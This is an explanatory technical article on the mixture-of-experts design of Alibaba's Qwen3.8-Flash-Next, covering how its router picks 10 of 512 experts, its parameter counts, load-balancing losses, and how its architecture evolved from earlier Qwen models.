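# The sparse mixture-of-experts architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

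## What is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a large language model that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released on 26 August 2026. It takes in text, images and video and produces text. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, subject to Qwen's own licence. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means that most of it consists of small sub-networks. It has more than 24,000 of these, but only a few hundred process any one piece of text. Its main network stores 125 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion at a time.

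### A preview of an architecture

Qwen released the model mainly to show its design. In the model card, which SautronH20's *Lexia.V0.05* reproduces on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the team presents it as an "experimental preview of the architecture that will underpin Qwen4". The name is a little confusing because it places the model in the Qwen3.8 series, although the internals belong to the next generation. Qwen tags the architecture "qwen4_exp" on its own download page.

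Qwen released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ahead of the full Qwen4 family to give developers time to prepare, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). Programs that run language models need specially written code for each kind of layer. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a launch-day post by the developers of one such program, SGLang, describes new code for nearly every part of the design. According to the same post, an earlier model, Qwen3-Next, previewed the architecture of Qwen3.5 in the same way.

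That evening, Alibaba also launched Qwen3.8-Flash, a paid service that runs on its own servers. Qwen describes it as the official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with extra production features. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash* lists function calling, web search in some regions, and a context length of 1,000,000 tokens. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) used the name Qwen3.8-Flash for both the service and the open model. The distinction matters when comparing test scores, because results from the hosted service may not apply to the downloaded model.

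One difference between them is context length, the amount of text a model can work with at once, including both prompt and answer. According to the model card, the open model handles 262,144 tokens natively and can be extended to as many as 1,000,000. Users have to turn on the extension themselves, with a technique such as YaRN that rescales the signals the model uses to track word order. Qwen advises doing so only for long texts, because the common implementations apply the same rescaling to short texts, which may reduce performance on them.

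### How a language model works

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, including some padding. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them sit in large matrices. The model applies these matrices in layers, one after another. A residual stream carries each token's information between layers. It is a vector that every layer takes as input and adds its output to. In the simplest case, a layer F turns the stream x into x + F(x), so an early layer's output stays in the sum for later layers to use.

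A layer has two sublayers. One mixes tokens by bringing information from earlier text to the current position. The other is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately using a few matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. A mixture of experts replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. For each token, a small learned component called the router scores the experts and selects the few that will process that token.

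The classic way to mix tokens is attention. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Full attention does this for the entire context, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons for every query head in every attention layer, or about 34 billion at 262,144 tokens.

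The software keeps old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token, by 24.75 KiB for this model according to a user on Qwen's discussion page who went through the configuration files. That figure includes the index for the model's sparse attention. One conversation at the full native length therefore needs about 6 GiB, and the total is this low only because three quarters of the layers keep no such cache.

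A model runs in two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, and on long prompts attention takes up most of that arithmetic. Decode generates one token at a time. Each step fetches weights and cached data from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory traffic becomes the bottleneck.

Engineers count arithmetic in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Using a parameter takes about two of them, one multiplication and one addition, so 6 billion active parameters mean roughly 12 billion FLOPs per token, not counting attention's comparisons. Training takes about three times as many per token, because it also involves calculating how to correct each parameter. The team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), bases its main claim about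 training compute on this kind of count. The earlier Qwen3.7-Plus has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion. The new model used about a third as many active parameters and a third as many training tokens, so its training took about a ninth as many FLOPs.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Continued pretraining (CPT) is a later stage of the same task, which Qwen used to train the model on sequences of 256K tokens and to introduce sparse attention. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but has not learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. The technical report mostly covers base models, while the model card covers the downloadable, post-trained model, so the two documents report different scores.

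### Three figures for one size

Published descriptions give the model's size as 125B, 176B or 180B parameters, depending on which parts they count. The backbone, the main network of 48 layers, has 125 billion parameters. Another 51 billion are in n-gram embedding tables, which store vectors that the model looks up using the last two or three tokens together. The remaining 4 billion are in the multi-token prediction (MTP) module, which drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation.

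SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, counts the tables with the backbone and the MTP module separately. Featherless' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) lists a figure that matches the full sum.

| Figure | Backbone, 125B | N-gram tables, 51B | MTP module, 4B | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125B | included | left out | left out | Headline of Qwen's model card |
| 176B | included | included | left out | SemiAnalysis |
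| 180B | included | included | included | Featherless |

The download size supports the largest parameter count. The same user on Qwen's discussion page gave the size as 360 GB, which is 180 billion parameters at two bytes each, the standard precision for these weights. 180B is therefore the figure to use for planning storage, since the headline figure omits about 30% of the total. The 6 billion active parameters are the relevant figure for the arithmetic per token.

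### One token's path through the model

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next looks up each token's ID in an embedding table and gets a vector of 2,560 values. This vector is the starting value for each of four parallel branches of the residual stream, so the stream carries 10,240 values per token. In an ordinary network, the stream would start with just one copy of the vector.

In layer 1, the token passes through a Gated DeltaNet (GDN) sublayer, which keeps a compressed, fixed-size memory of all the earlier text, and then through an expert sublayer. Before each sublayer, the model blends the four branches into a single vector of 2,560 values. Afterwards, it adds the sublayer's output back to every branch, scaled differently for each one.

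At layer 2, the model uses the current token and the one or two before it to look up sixteen short rows in the big n-gram tables. Joined end to end, the rows form another vector of 2,560 values, which the model adjusts to the context and adds to the stream. The lookup keys are sequences of tokens, and a single token can be a whole word, although *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes the keys as fragments of two and three characters. Because the lookup needs only the token numbers, the software can fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the GPU is still working on layer 1.

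After that the pattern is regular. The model card writes it as

12 × (3 × (Gated DeltaNet → MoE) → 1 × (Qwen Sparse Attention → MoE))

which makes 48 layers in twelve blocks of four. Layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 48 use attention, and the other 36 use GDN; LMSYS report the same split. The attention is of a sparse kind, Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), in which a cheap scoring module, the indexer, picks out roughly 2,000 earlier tokens and the layer reads only those. An expert sublayer follows the token mixer in all 48 layers. It holds 512 experts, of which the router selects ten for each token, and an eleventh that always runs.

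After layer 48, the model blends the four branches one last time, and an output matrix turns the result into a score for each vocabulary entry. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token. The MTP module can then draft a few more tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. The main model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects.

### What the design is for

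Qiu and colleagues present four components as the substance of the design and match each to a bottleneck:

- The GDN hybrid limits the cost of long texts, since only one layer in four has to keep a growing cache.
- QSA cuts the cost of the attention layers that remain, including the cost of searching the context for the tokens worth reading.
- The Gated Residual (GR), the four-branch stream with its learned blending, addresses crowding in a single stream, where a feature from an early layer competes with everything that later layers add.
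- The n-gram embedding adds capacity with almost no extra arithmetic, in tables that can stay outside the GPU's scarce memory.

This list omits the mixture of experts itself because Qwen carried it over from earlier models. The model card also lists four items, but it combines GDN and QSA into one and counts the training recipe as the fourth.

### Three tests for every change

Researchers usually judge a change to a language model by its loss, which is the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, and a drop of 0.01 means the model gives the right token about 1% more probability on average. Loss takes little compute to measure and is fairly smooth, but it doesn't fully measure what a model can do, so Qiu and colleagues assessed each candidate change in three ways.

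They considered both loss and benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields. Most of this work used smaller models, such as one with 25 billion parameters and 3 billion active. The two measures sometimes diverged. Widening the residual stream to four branches with fixed blending weights lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the benchmark average by 1.58 points. Letting the weights depend on the text lowered the loss by only another 0.002 but raised the average by another 1.98 points. Larger n-gram tables, by contrast, kept reducing the loss after the benchmark gains had levelled off. The report gives one result per variant and no error bars, so a gap of two points across nine benchmarks is decent evidence, but a gap of a few tenths is weak evidence.

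The team measured overhead separately for training, prefill and decode, because a change can add little to one and a lot to another. For example, with fixed weights the wider residual stream adds almost no arithmetic, but the hardware has to move four branches instead of one, which slows decode because memory traffic limits its speed. In response, the team left out an operation that exchanged information among the branches and tested a more compact number format for storing them.

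The remaining test concerned training itself. A new architecture can change the best learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the best batch size (how much text goes into each update), so the team fitted both again. It also checked for loss spikes, sudden jumps that can occur in large training runs and may force engineers to go back to an earlier save. Waiting for spikes at full scale would be very expensive, so the researchers provoked them in smaller models by holding the learning rate at two or four times its best value. To pass, the new recipe had to be at least as stable as the Qwen3.5 recipe under the same stress. This standard is relative, but sensible, because Qwen had already trained large models with the older recipe.

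Despite all of this, some faults appeared only after post-training. When the researchers removed position information from the attention layers, pretraining results hardly changed, but the post-trained model much more often failed to stop generating. A shortcut that used only two of the four residual branches also seemed to do almost no harm until post-training, when quality clearly dropped. The team caught both problems because it had carried those variants through post-training, and it rejected the changes. Testing every idea this way would be too slow and expensive, and Qiu and colleagues name evaluation speed as their tightest constraint. Choices based only on pretraining results could still hide similar faults.

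## How are about 6 billion of 125 billion parameters chosen for each token?

Most of the roughly 6 billion parameters are the same for every token, because the attention and GDN layers, the residual gates and the output matrix always apply all their weights. Only the expert sublayers involve a choice, with a router picking ten experts in each layer. Those experts account for about 2.4 billion parameters per token, out of the 121 billion that all the experts hold.

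### How the router picks ten experts

The router is a single matrix, W, with a row of 2,560 numbers for each expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives 512 scores, s = Wx. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), with j running over all 512 experts

The layer runs the ten experts with the highest probabilities and skips the other 502. Since the ten probabilities add up to less than one, the layer divides each of them by their sum:

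g_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j, with j running over the ten selected experts

If the ten add up to 0.25, for example, an expert with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.2. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the ten experts' outputs, plus that of the eleventh, shared expert:

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x) + σ(u·x) E_shared(x)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and u is a learned vector. The model can therefore weight the shared expert's output differently for each token, although it always computes that output. The usual reason for a shared expert is that it can learn what is useful for nearly all tokens, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

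Qwen's model card gives the number of experts but not these formulas, and the technical report has no section on the expert layer. The formulas come from public code for Qwen3-Next, the earlier preview model, which also runs 10 of 512 experts. The documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, lists rescaling the ten weights as a default. MaxText, a training library from Google, includes the learned gate on the shared expert. The developer nholmber (2026) proposed a change to vLLM that uses softmax for routing and a sigmoid for that gate. Judging from this code, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next probably works the same way.

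Each layer has its own router, so a token can go to a different set of experts in layer 2 than in layer 1. Over the whole network, it passes through 480 routed experts and 48 shared ones. Each router works on the token's current vector, which contains information from the surrounding text, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

### Inside one expert

The experts are of a type known as SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

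E(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

W_gate and W_up each turn the 2,560 values of x into 640. The function SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists of 640 values entry by entry, so each value in the first list scales the matching value in the second. W_down turns the result back into 2,560 values. Together, the three matrices give an expert 3 × 2,560 × 640 = 4,915,200 parameters.

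These dimensions come from the model card, and people who inspected the files found the same. The Hugging Face user who worked out the cache size also read the weight index and counted 121 billion stored expert parameters, of which 2.6 billion run for each token. Another user, lesj0610, published a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face and reported checking that each of the 48 layers had exactly 1,536 expert matrices, three for each of 512 experts.

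The totals follow directly:

- Routed experts stored: 48 × 512 × 4.9152 million = 120.8 billion
- Routed and shared experts used per token: 48 × 11 × 4.9152 million = 2.6 billion

Each expert is tiny, but having many of them allows variety, because there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 out of 512 in a single layer. It is less clear why Qwen chose these numbers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* contains no ablation of expert count or size. The closest experiment removed experts to make room for n-gram tables, so it changed two things at once. There is no published evidence that 512 experts of width 640 work better than, say, 256 experts of width 1,280.

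### Does the total reach 6 billion?

The experts contain less than half of the active parameters. Readers can work out the rest from the dimensions on the model card and the equations in the technical report.

The 36 GDN layers are the largest item. Each layer has two matrices of 2,560 × 2,048 for the queries and keys, and three of 2,560 × 6,144 for the values, the output gate and the output. Two small projections that control the layer's memory bring the total to 57.9 million parameters per layer, or 2.09 billion across all 36 layers.

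Each of the 12 attention layers has 24 query heads of width 256, again making 6,144 values, but only two key heads and two value heads. A layer comes to 49.8 million parameters, including those for an output gate that scales the result of attention. The vLLM code for Qwen3-Next applies this gate as a sigmoid. The parameter count assumes one gate value per channel, and the total would be about 0.2 billion smaller with one per head.

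The Gated Residual has a separate module for each of the 96 sublayers. Each module uses about 6.6 million parameters to compress the stream's 10,240 values to 320 and expand them again. The output head is a 2,560 × 248,320 matrix.

| Part | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 120.80B | 2.36B |
| Shared experts | 0.24B | 0.24B |
| Routers | 0.06B | 0.06B |
| GDN layers | 2.09B | 2.09B |
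| Attention layers, with indexer | 0.62B | 0.62B |
| Residual gates | 0.63B | 0.63B |
| Projections for the n-gram vectors | 0.03B | 0.03B |
| Output head | 0.64B | 0.64B |
| Input embedding | 0.64B | one row |
| Total | 125.7B | 6.7B |

The table leaves out the vision encoder, the n-gram tables and the MTP module. Its stored total is within 1% of Qwen's 125B, so it is unlikely to be missing any large part of the 125B. lesj0610 separately put the residual gates at about 0.6 billion parameters and the indexer at about 0.02 billion, which matches the calculation here.

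The active parameters total 6.7 billion with the output head and 6.0 billion without it. Qwen hasn't published its own breakdown, but the headline figure of 6B fits a count that leaves out the head. The head runs whenever the model generates a token, so 6.7 billion is the better number for estimating arithmetic per generated token.

### Could the real figure be 4 billion?

For each token, the experts use 2.6 billion parameters and the GDN layers use 2.1 billion, for a total of 4.7 billion before counting anything else. That is already more than the "roughly 4B active parameters" claimed by a critic on Qwen's Hugging Face discussion page, who argued that Qwen's 6B figure is marketing. The critic mentioned ten small experts, a shared one and "a thin attention stack", but didn't add up their parameters.

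The critic may have left those layers out. Without GDN and the residual gates, the table adds up to 3.9 billion parameters. Treating all 48 token mixers as ordinary attention layers without output gates gives a similar number, 4.2 billion.

The user who read the weight index estimated that generating one token at the full native context requires reading 11.5 GiB from memory, including roughly 240 MiB of cached data. At two bytes per parameter, the rest is about 6.05 billion parameters, which is very close to the table's total without the output head.

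Each token uses ten of the routed experts in a layer and leaves about 98% of them unused, which the same critic called "dormant". A different token can use a different ten, so the extra parameters are useful as long as the router spreads tokens across the experts.

### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

By default, a router ends up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, while the rest waste memory. At the start of training, some experts get slightly higher scores by chance, so they process more tokens. Each expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so these experts improve faster than the others, and the router learns to score them even higher.

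Imbalance also slows the model down. Large models usually keep different experts on different GPUs, and a layer can't finish until the busiest GPU is done.

The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. For N experts it is

L = N Σ_i f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Suppose a layer has 512 experts and runs ten per token. With perfectly even use, every f_i is 10/512 and every P_i is 1/512, so L = 10. If all tokens go to the same ten experts, with equal probabilities of 0.1, then L = 512. The counts f_i can't be adjusted directly, but the probabilities can. An expert's probability adds to the penalty in proportion to how busy the expert is, so training pushes down the busiest ones most.

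The penalty is normally small compared with the prediction error. vLLM's documentation gives a default multiplier of 0.001 for Qwen3-Next. If the penalty were too large, training would favor using the experts evenly over sending tokens to the right ones.

### Balancing over the whole batch

How well this works depends on which tokens go into the average. Training splits each batch across many GPUs, and common software formerly computed the penalty separately on each one. A GPU may hold only a few texts at a time, often all from the same field. If they are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, which prevents any of them from specializing in it.

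Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, proposed computing the balance over the whole batch instead, which they call the global batch. Several of them later worked on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Their method adds up the expert counts from all GPUs before calculating f_i:

L_global = N Σ_i f̄_i P̄_i

The bars mean averages over the whole batch rather than over each GPU's tokens. Suppose there are two experts and two GPUs, where one GPU holds code and the other holds novels. The router sends all the code to expert A and all the novels to expert B, with full confidence. Calculated on each GPU separately, the penalty is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the worst possible value. Over the whole batch, each expert gets half the tokens, so the penalty is 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1, the value for perfectly even use.

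The extra communication slowed training by less than 3% in suitable configurations, since the GPUs exchange only one number per expert. When there are too few GPUs to hold the global batch at once, the software processes it in several steps and keeps a running count.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested the change on models of three sizes. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

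| Model (total / active) | Training tokens | Sequences in the balance | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 15B / 2.5B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 15B model's improvement in perplexity corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.03, which is large for a change that adds almost no arithmetic. Most of the benefit came from the first increases in the number of sequences the balance covered. In the smallest model, perplexity kept falling as that number grew, but more slowly beyond 128. Widening the balance from two sequences to eight helped more than raising the number of active routed experts from four to six, which requires much more computation.

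A larger batch contains more tokens and more kinds of text, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two, the researchers kept the number of tokens small but drew them at random from the entire batch. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full global balancing, so the variety of the text matters much more than the number of tokens.

The experts also became more specialized with global balancing. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on the mathematics texts, whereas with balancing on each GPU, none exceeded 0.15 on the code or mathematics texts.

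Alibaba has not documented whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses this loss. The technical report describes no balancing method and cites *Demons in the Detail* only once, where the team argues that a larger batch gives each expert enough varied tokens per update, which plausibly helps experts specialize. The report and that paper share some authors, so global balancing is a reasonable guess. The report also has no statistics on how evenly the finished model uses its experts.

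### What sparsity saves

Sparsity reduces the arithmetic needed for each token, both in training and in use. Running all 513 experts in every layer would take about 47 times as much expert computation as running 11. Using every backbone parameter would take about 19 times as much arithmetic per token across the whole model.

Using only some of the parameters for each token doesn't save storage, because any of the 512 experts may be needed for the next token and the software has to keep all of them available. At two bytes per parameter, the routed experts take up about 242 GB, two thirds of the full download. A dense model with 6.7 billion parameters would do a similar amount of arithmetic but need only about 13 GB for its weights.

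Memory traffic depends on how many tokens the hardware processes together. For a single token, each layer reads only ten routed experts. A server with many users processes many tokens at once, and the router sends them to different experts. If the choices were random and independent, 32 tokens would need about 240 of the 512 experts in a layer, and 128 tokens would need about 471, so the hardware would read nearly all the expert weights at every step. It would still do much less arithmetic than a dense 125B model, and tokens sent to the same expert would share one read of its weights. SemiAnalysis points out that spreading experts across GPUs also adds communication, because each token's data has to travel to the right GPU and back.

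### Is it equivalent to a 27B dense model?

A popular rule of thumb is that a mixture of experts performs about as well as a dense model of size √(total × active). For this model, √(125 × 6) is about 27 billion parameters. It is reasonable to expect a sparse model to perform like a dense model somewhere between its active and total sizes, but there is no theoretical basis for using the geometric mean to pick the size.

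The result also depends on which parameters one counts. Using 6.7 billion active parameters gives 29 billion. Using 6 billion active parameters and adding the n-gram tables to the total gives 32 billion.

Qwen has a dense model of almost exactly the predicted size, Qwen3.8-27B. The base version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat it on all 14 benchmarks in the technical report, so the rule seems to underestimate the sparse model here. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new model also has a different residual stream and n-gram tables, and the report doesn't give the number of training tokens for the 27B model.

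The rule does worse when comparing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with Qwen3.7-Plus. The older model should match a dense model of about 82 billion parameters (√(397 × 17)), three times the new model's figure. Yet the new base model scored higher on eight of the 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. The formula uses only the two parameter counts, so it can't predict much when the training data, training method or other parts of the architecture change between models.

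Even for models trained the same way, the rule must fail at the extremes. It would also give 27 billion for a model with 750 billion parameters and only 1 billion active, and for one with 50 billion parameters and 15 billion active. A proper test would train dense and sparse models on the same data with the same recipe, and vary the number and size of the experts. Qwen has published no such comparison for this architecture, so 27 billion is at best a rough guess at the model's dense equivalent.

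## How does it differ from earlier Qwen mixture-of-experts models?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has nearly the same expert layer as Qwen3-Next, the preview model of September 2025, and most of its new parts are outside the experts. Qwen made its larger changes to the experts between February 2024 and September 2025, when the number of routed experts per layer rose from 60 to 512.

### From 60 experts to 512

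The table lists Qwen's main mixture-of-experts models. "Share used" is the fraction of a layer's routed experts that process a given token.

| Model | Date | Total / active parameters | Routed experts | Used per token | Share used | Shared experts | Token-mixing layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Feb 2024 | 14.3B / 2.7B | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 4 | Full attention |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Jul 2024 | 57B / 14B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 8 | Full attention |
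| Qwen3-30B-A3B | May 2025 | 30.5B / 3.3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none | Full attention |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 235B / 22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none | Full attention |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Sep 2025 | 80B / 3B | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1 | 3 GDN to 1 full attention |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Feb 2026 | 397B / 17B | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1 | 3 GDN to 1 full attention |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Jun 2026 | 397B / 17B | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | unpublished | GDN and full attention |
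| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1 | 3 GDN to 1 full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 125B / 6B | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1 | 3 GDN to 1 QSA |

The dates for Qwen2 and Qwen3 come from their technical reports, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the exact size of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3.7-Plus, so its size comes from a comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. ApX's *Qwen3.7 Plus* dates the model to 1 June 2026 but lists it as dense, which can't be right if it uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has the same total and active parameter counts, so the two models probably have the same expert layout.

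The share of routed experts that each token uses nearly doubled in Qwen2, then dropped to 6.3% in Qwen3 and 2.0% in Qwen3-Next. If shared experts are included, a token uses 22% of the experts in a Qwen2 layer and 2.1% in a Qwen3.8-Flash-Next layer.

### Why the experts became smaller

A simple way to build a mixture of experts is to put several full-sized feed-forward networks in each layer. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has eight and runs two for each token. Qwen used smaller experts from the start. If each of Mixtral's experts became eight smaller ones, a layer would have 64 experts and run 16. Storage and arithmetic would stay the same, but the router could choose from about 5 × 10¹⁴ combinations instead of 28. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives this variety as the reason for using smaller experts.

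Qwen wrote in its announcement of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B that its experiments had found 64 experts, including the shared ones, to be optimal. It published no results for other numbers, and later models used two and then eight times as many. At most, 64 was the best choice for a small model trained in a particular way.

That training started from a finished dense model, a method called upcycling, because Qwen's first experiments suggested that training a mixture of experts from scratch was inefficient. Yang and colleagues describe the steps for Qwen2-57B-A14B, which grew out of Qwen2-7B:

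1. Copy the dense model's feed-forward network, which is 18,944 values wide, several times.
2. Shuffle the order of those values within each copy, so that slices from different copies contain different mixtures.
3. Cut out slices 2,560 values wide, each of which becomes an expert.
4. Replace half of each expert's parameters with random numbers, to make the experts more diverse.

The team then trained the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens. Upcycling saved a lot of computation. Qwen reports that Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B cost 75% less to train than the dense Qwen1.5-7B and ran 1.74 times as fast on one GPU. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (62.5 against 61.0) but lower on multilingual tests (40.8 against 45.2).

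Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models went through the same three pretraining stages as its dense models, on about 36 trillion tokens. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they used a fifth as many active parameters as the dense models and performed about as well. This is better evidence for the benefits of sparsity than a comparison across generations, because the training data were the same.

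### Shared experts, dropped and restored

Half of the experts that processed each token in Qwen's first two mixture-of-experts models were shared, four of eight in Qwen1.5-MoE and eight of sixteen in Qwen2. Yang and colleagues gave the usual reason for shared experts, which is that they serve many kinds of tasks.

Qwen3 dropped shared experts. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives no separate reason for this and credits the model's improved performance to several changes together, including load balancing over the global batch. Qiu and colleagues had tested that balancing method on models with shared experts, so the two choices don't depend on each other.

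The benchmarks can't separate the effects either. Qwen3-235B-A22B beat Qwen2.5-Plus, an earlier mixture-of-experts model with 271 billion parameters, on all 15 benchmarks in the report. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 71.8 against 62.8. But Qwen had also doubled the amount of training data.

Some outside evidence supports dropping shared experts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding a shared expert to Mellum 2, another language model, brought no measurable improvement in quality and slowed the model down because it required extra computation for every token.

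Qwen3-Next brought back a single shared expert, again without a separate explanation. This expert is only one of the eleven that process a token, so its role is much smaller than before. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has one. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study based on its own runs of the model, describes the shared expert as gated, which supports the routing formula inferred from the Qwen3-Next code. The Mellum 2 result suggests that Qwen may gain little from this expert, but that test was on a different model and Qwen has published none of its own.

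### The jump from 128 to 512

Qwen gave a reason for using many more experts when it announced Qwen3-Next. It reported that adding expert parameters while keeping the number of active experts fixed steadily reduced training loss, as long as the load was balanced globally.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Next both have 48 layers and about 3 billion active parameters, so comparing them shows how the design changed. The older model has 30.5 billion parameters in total and 6,144 routed experts, so each expert has at most 5.0 million parameters. Each expert in Qwen3-Next has 3.1 million. Qwen3-Next runs eleven experts per layer, using 35 million parameters, while the older model runs eight, using at most 40 million. The routed experts in Qwen3-Next hold 77 billion parameters in total, at least two and a half times as many as those in the older model.

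To stop chance differences from giving some experts an early lead, Qwen also normalized the router's parameters at initialization.

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and reported using less than 80% of the GPU hours of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because Qwen3-Next was trained on 42% as many tokens, it may not have used less GPU time per token. If the true figure is close to 80%, it used nearly twice as much per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the overall reduction came from training on fewer tokens.

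Qwen reports that the post-trained Qwen3-Next scored 80.6 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That is higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B's 78.4 but lower than the 83.0 of the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. These results can't show how much the extra experts contributed, because Qwen also changed the attention layers, the normalization and the training data.

### How Qwen3-Next became Qwen3.5

vLLM (2025) announced support for Qwen3-Next on 11 September 2025. Qwen's own announcement ended with a plan to refine the architecture into Qwen3.5, and the first Qwen3.5 model came out about five months later, in mid-February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

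Qwen3-Next's main novelty was mixing GDN layers with full attention layers. GDN is faster than full attention on long texts but worse at recalling details. In Qwen's experiments, using three GDN layers for each attention layer worked better than using either type alone. LMSYS confirms that Qwen kept this hybrid from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

The next table compares the dimensions of Qwen3-Next with those of three later models. The last row is a calculation from the others.

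| | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 60 | 92 | 48 |
| Values in a token's vector | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2,560 |
| Width of an expert | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 640 |
| GDN heads (value / query and key) | 32 / 16 | 64 / 16 | 128 / 16 | 48 / 16 |
| Attention heads (query / key and value) | 16 / 2 | 32 / 2 | 64 / 4 | 24 / 2 |
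| Parameters in routed experts | 77B | 387B | 2,371B | 121B |

ApX's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives the expert width for the largest model, and most of the other figures come from Qwen's model cards. In all four models, an expert is exactly a quarter as wide as the token's vector. If that vector has d values, an expert's three matrices together have 3 × d × d/4 = ¾d² parameters. With 512 experts in each of L layers, the routed experts have

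512 × L × ¾d² = 384 L d²

parameters. This one formula accounts for about 97% to 99% of the published total of each model. Qwen therefore changed the size of its largest models mainly by changing the depth and the vector width, while keeping the expert layout the same. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 30 times as many parameters as the preview, yet vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* lists the same 512 routed experts, ten active ones and one shared expert.

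Qwen trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together from an early stage and expanded its language coverage from Qwen3's 119 languages and dialects to 201. The vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3 to 248,320, including padding.

The expert layout also varied within the Qwen3.5 family. According to logdew's personal blog post *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series*, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had only 256 routed experts per layer and used eight of them, plus a shared one. The preview was a good guide to the flagship's layout, but not to the number of experts in every size.

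### What Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept and replaced

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inherited these parts from Qwen3-Next:

- **The expert layout.** The numbers of routed, active and shared experts are unchanged.
- **The order of the layers.** Both models repeat the same block of four layers twelve times.
- **Gated attention.** Qwen found that the output gate helps prevent attention from piling up on one uninformative token and stops a few values in the network from becoming far larger than the rest.
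- **Zero-centred normalization.** This limits the growth of the learned scaling factors that the model applies after normalizing a vector.

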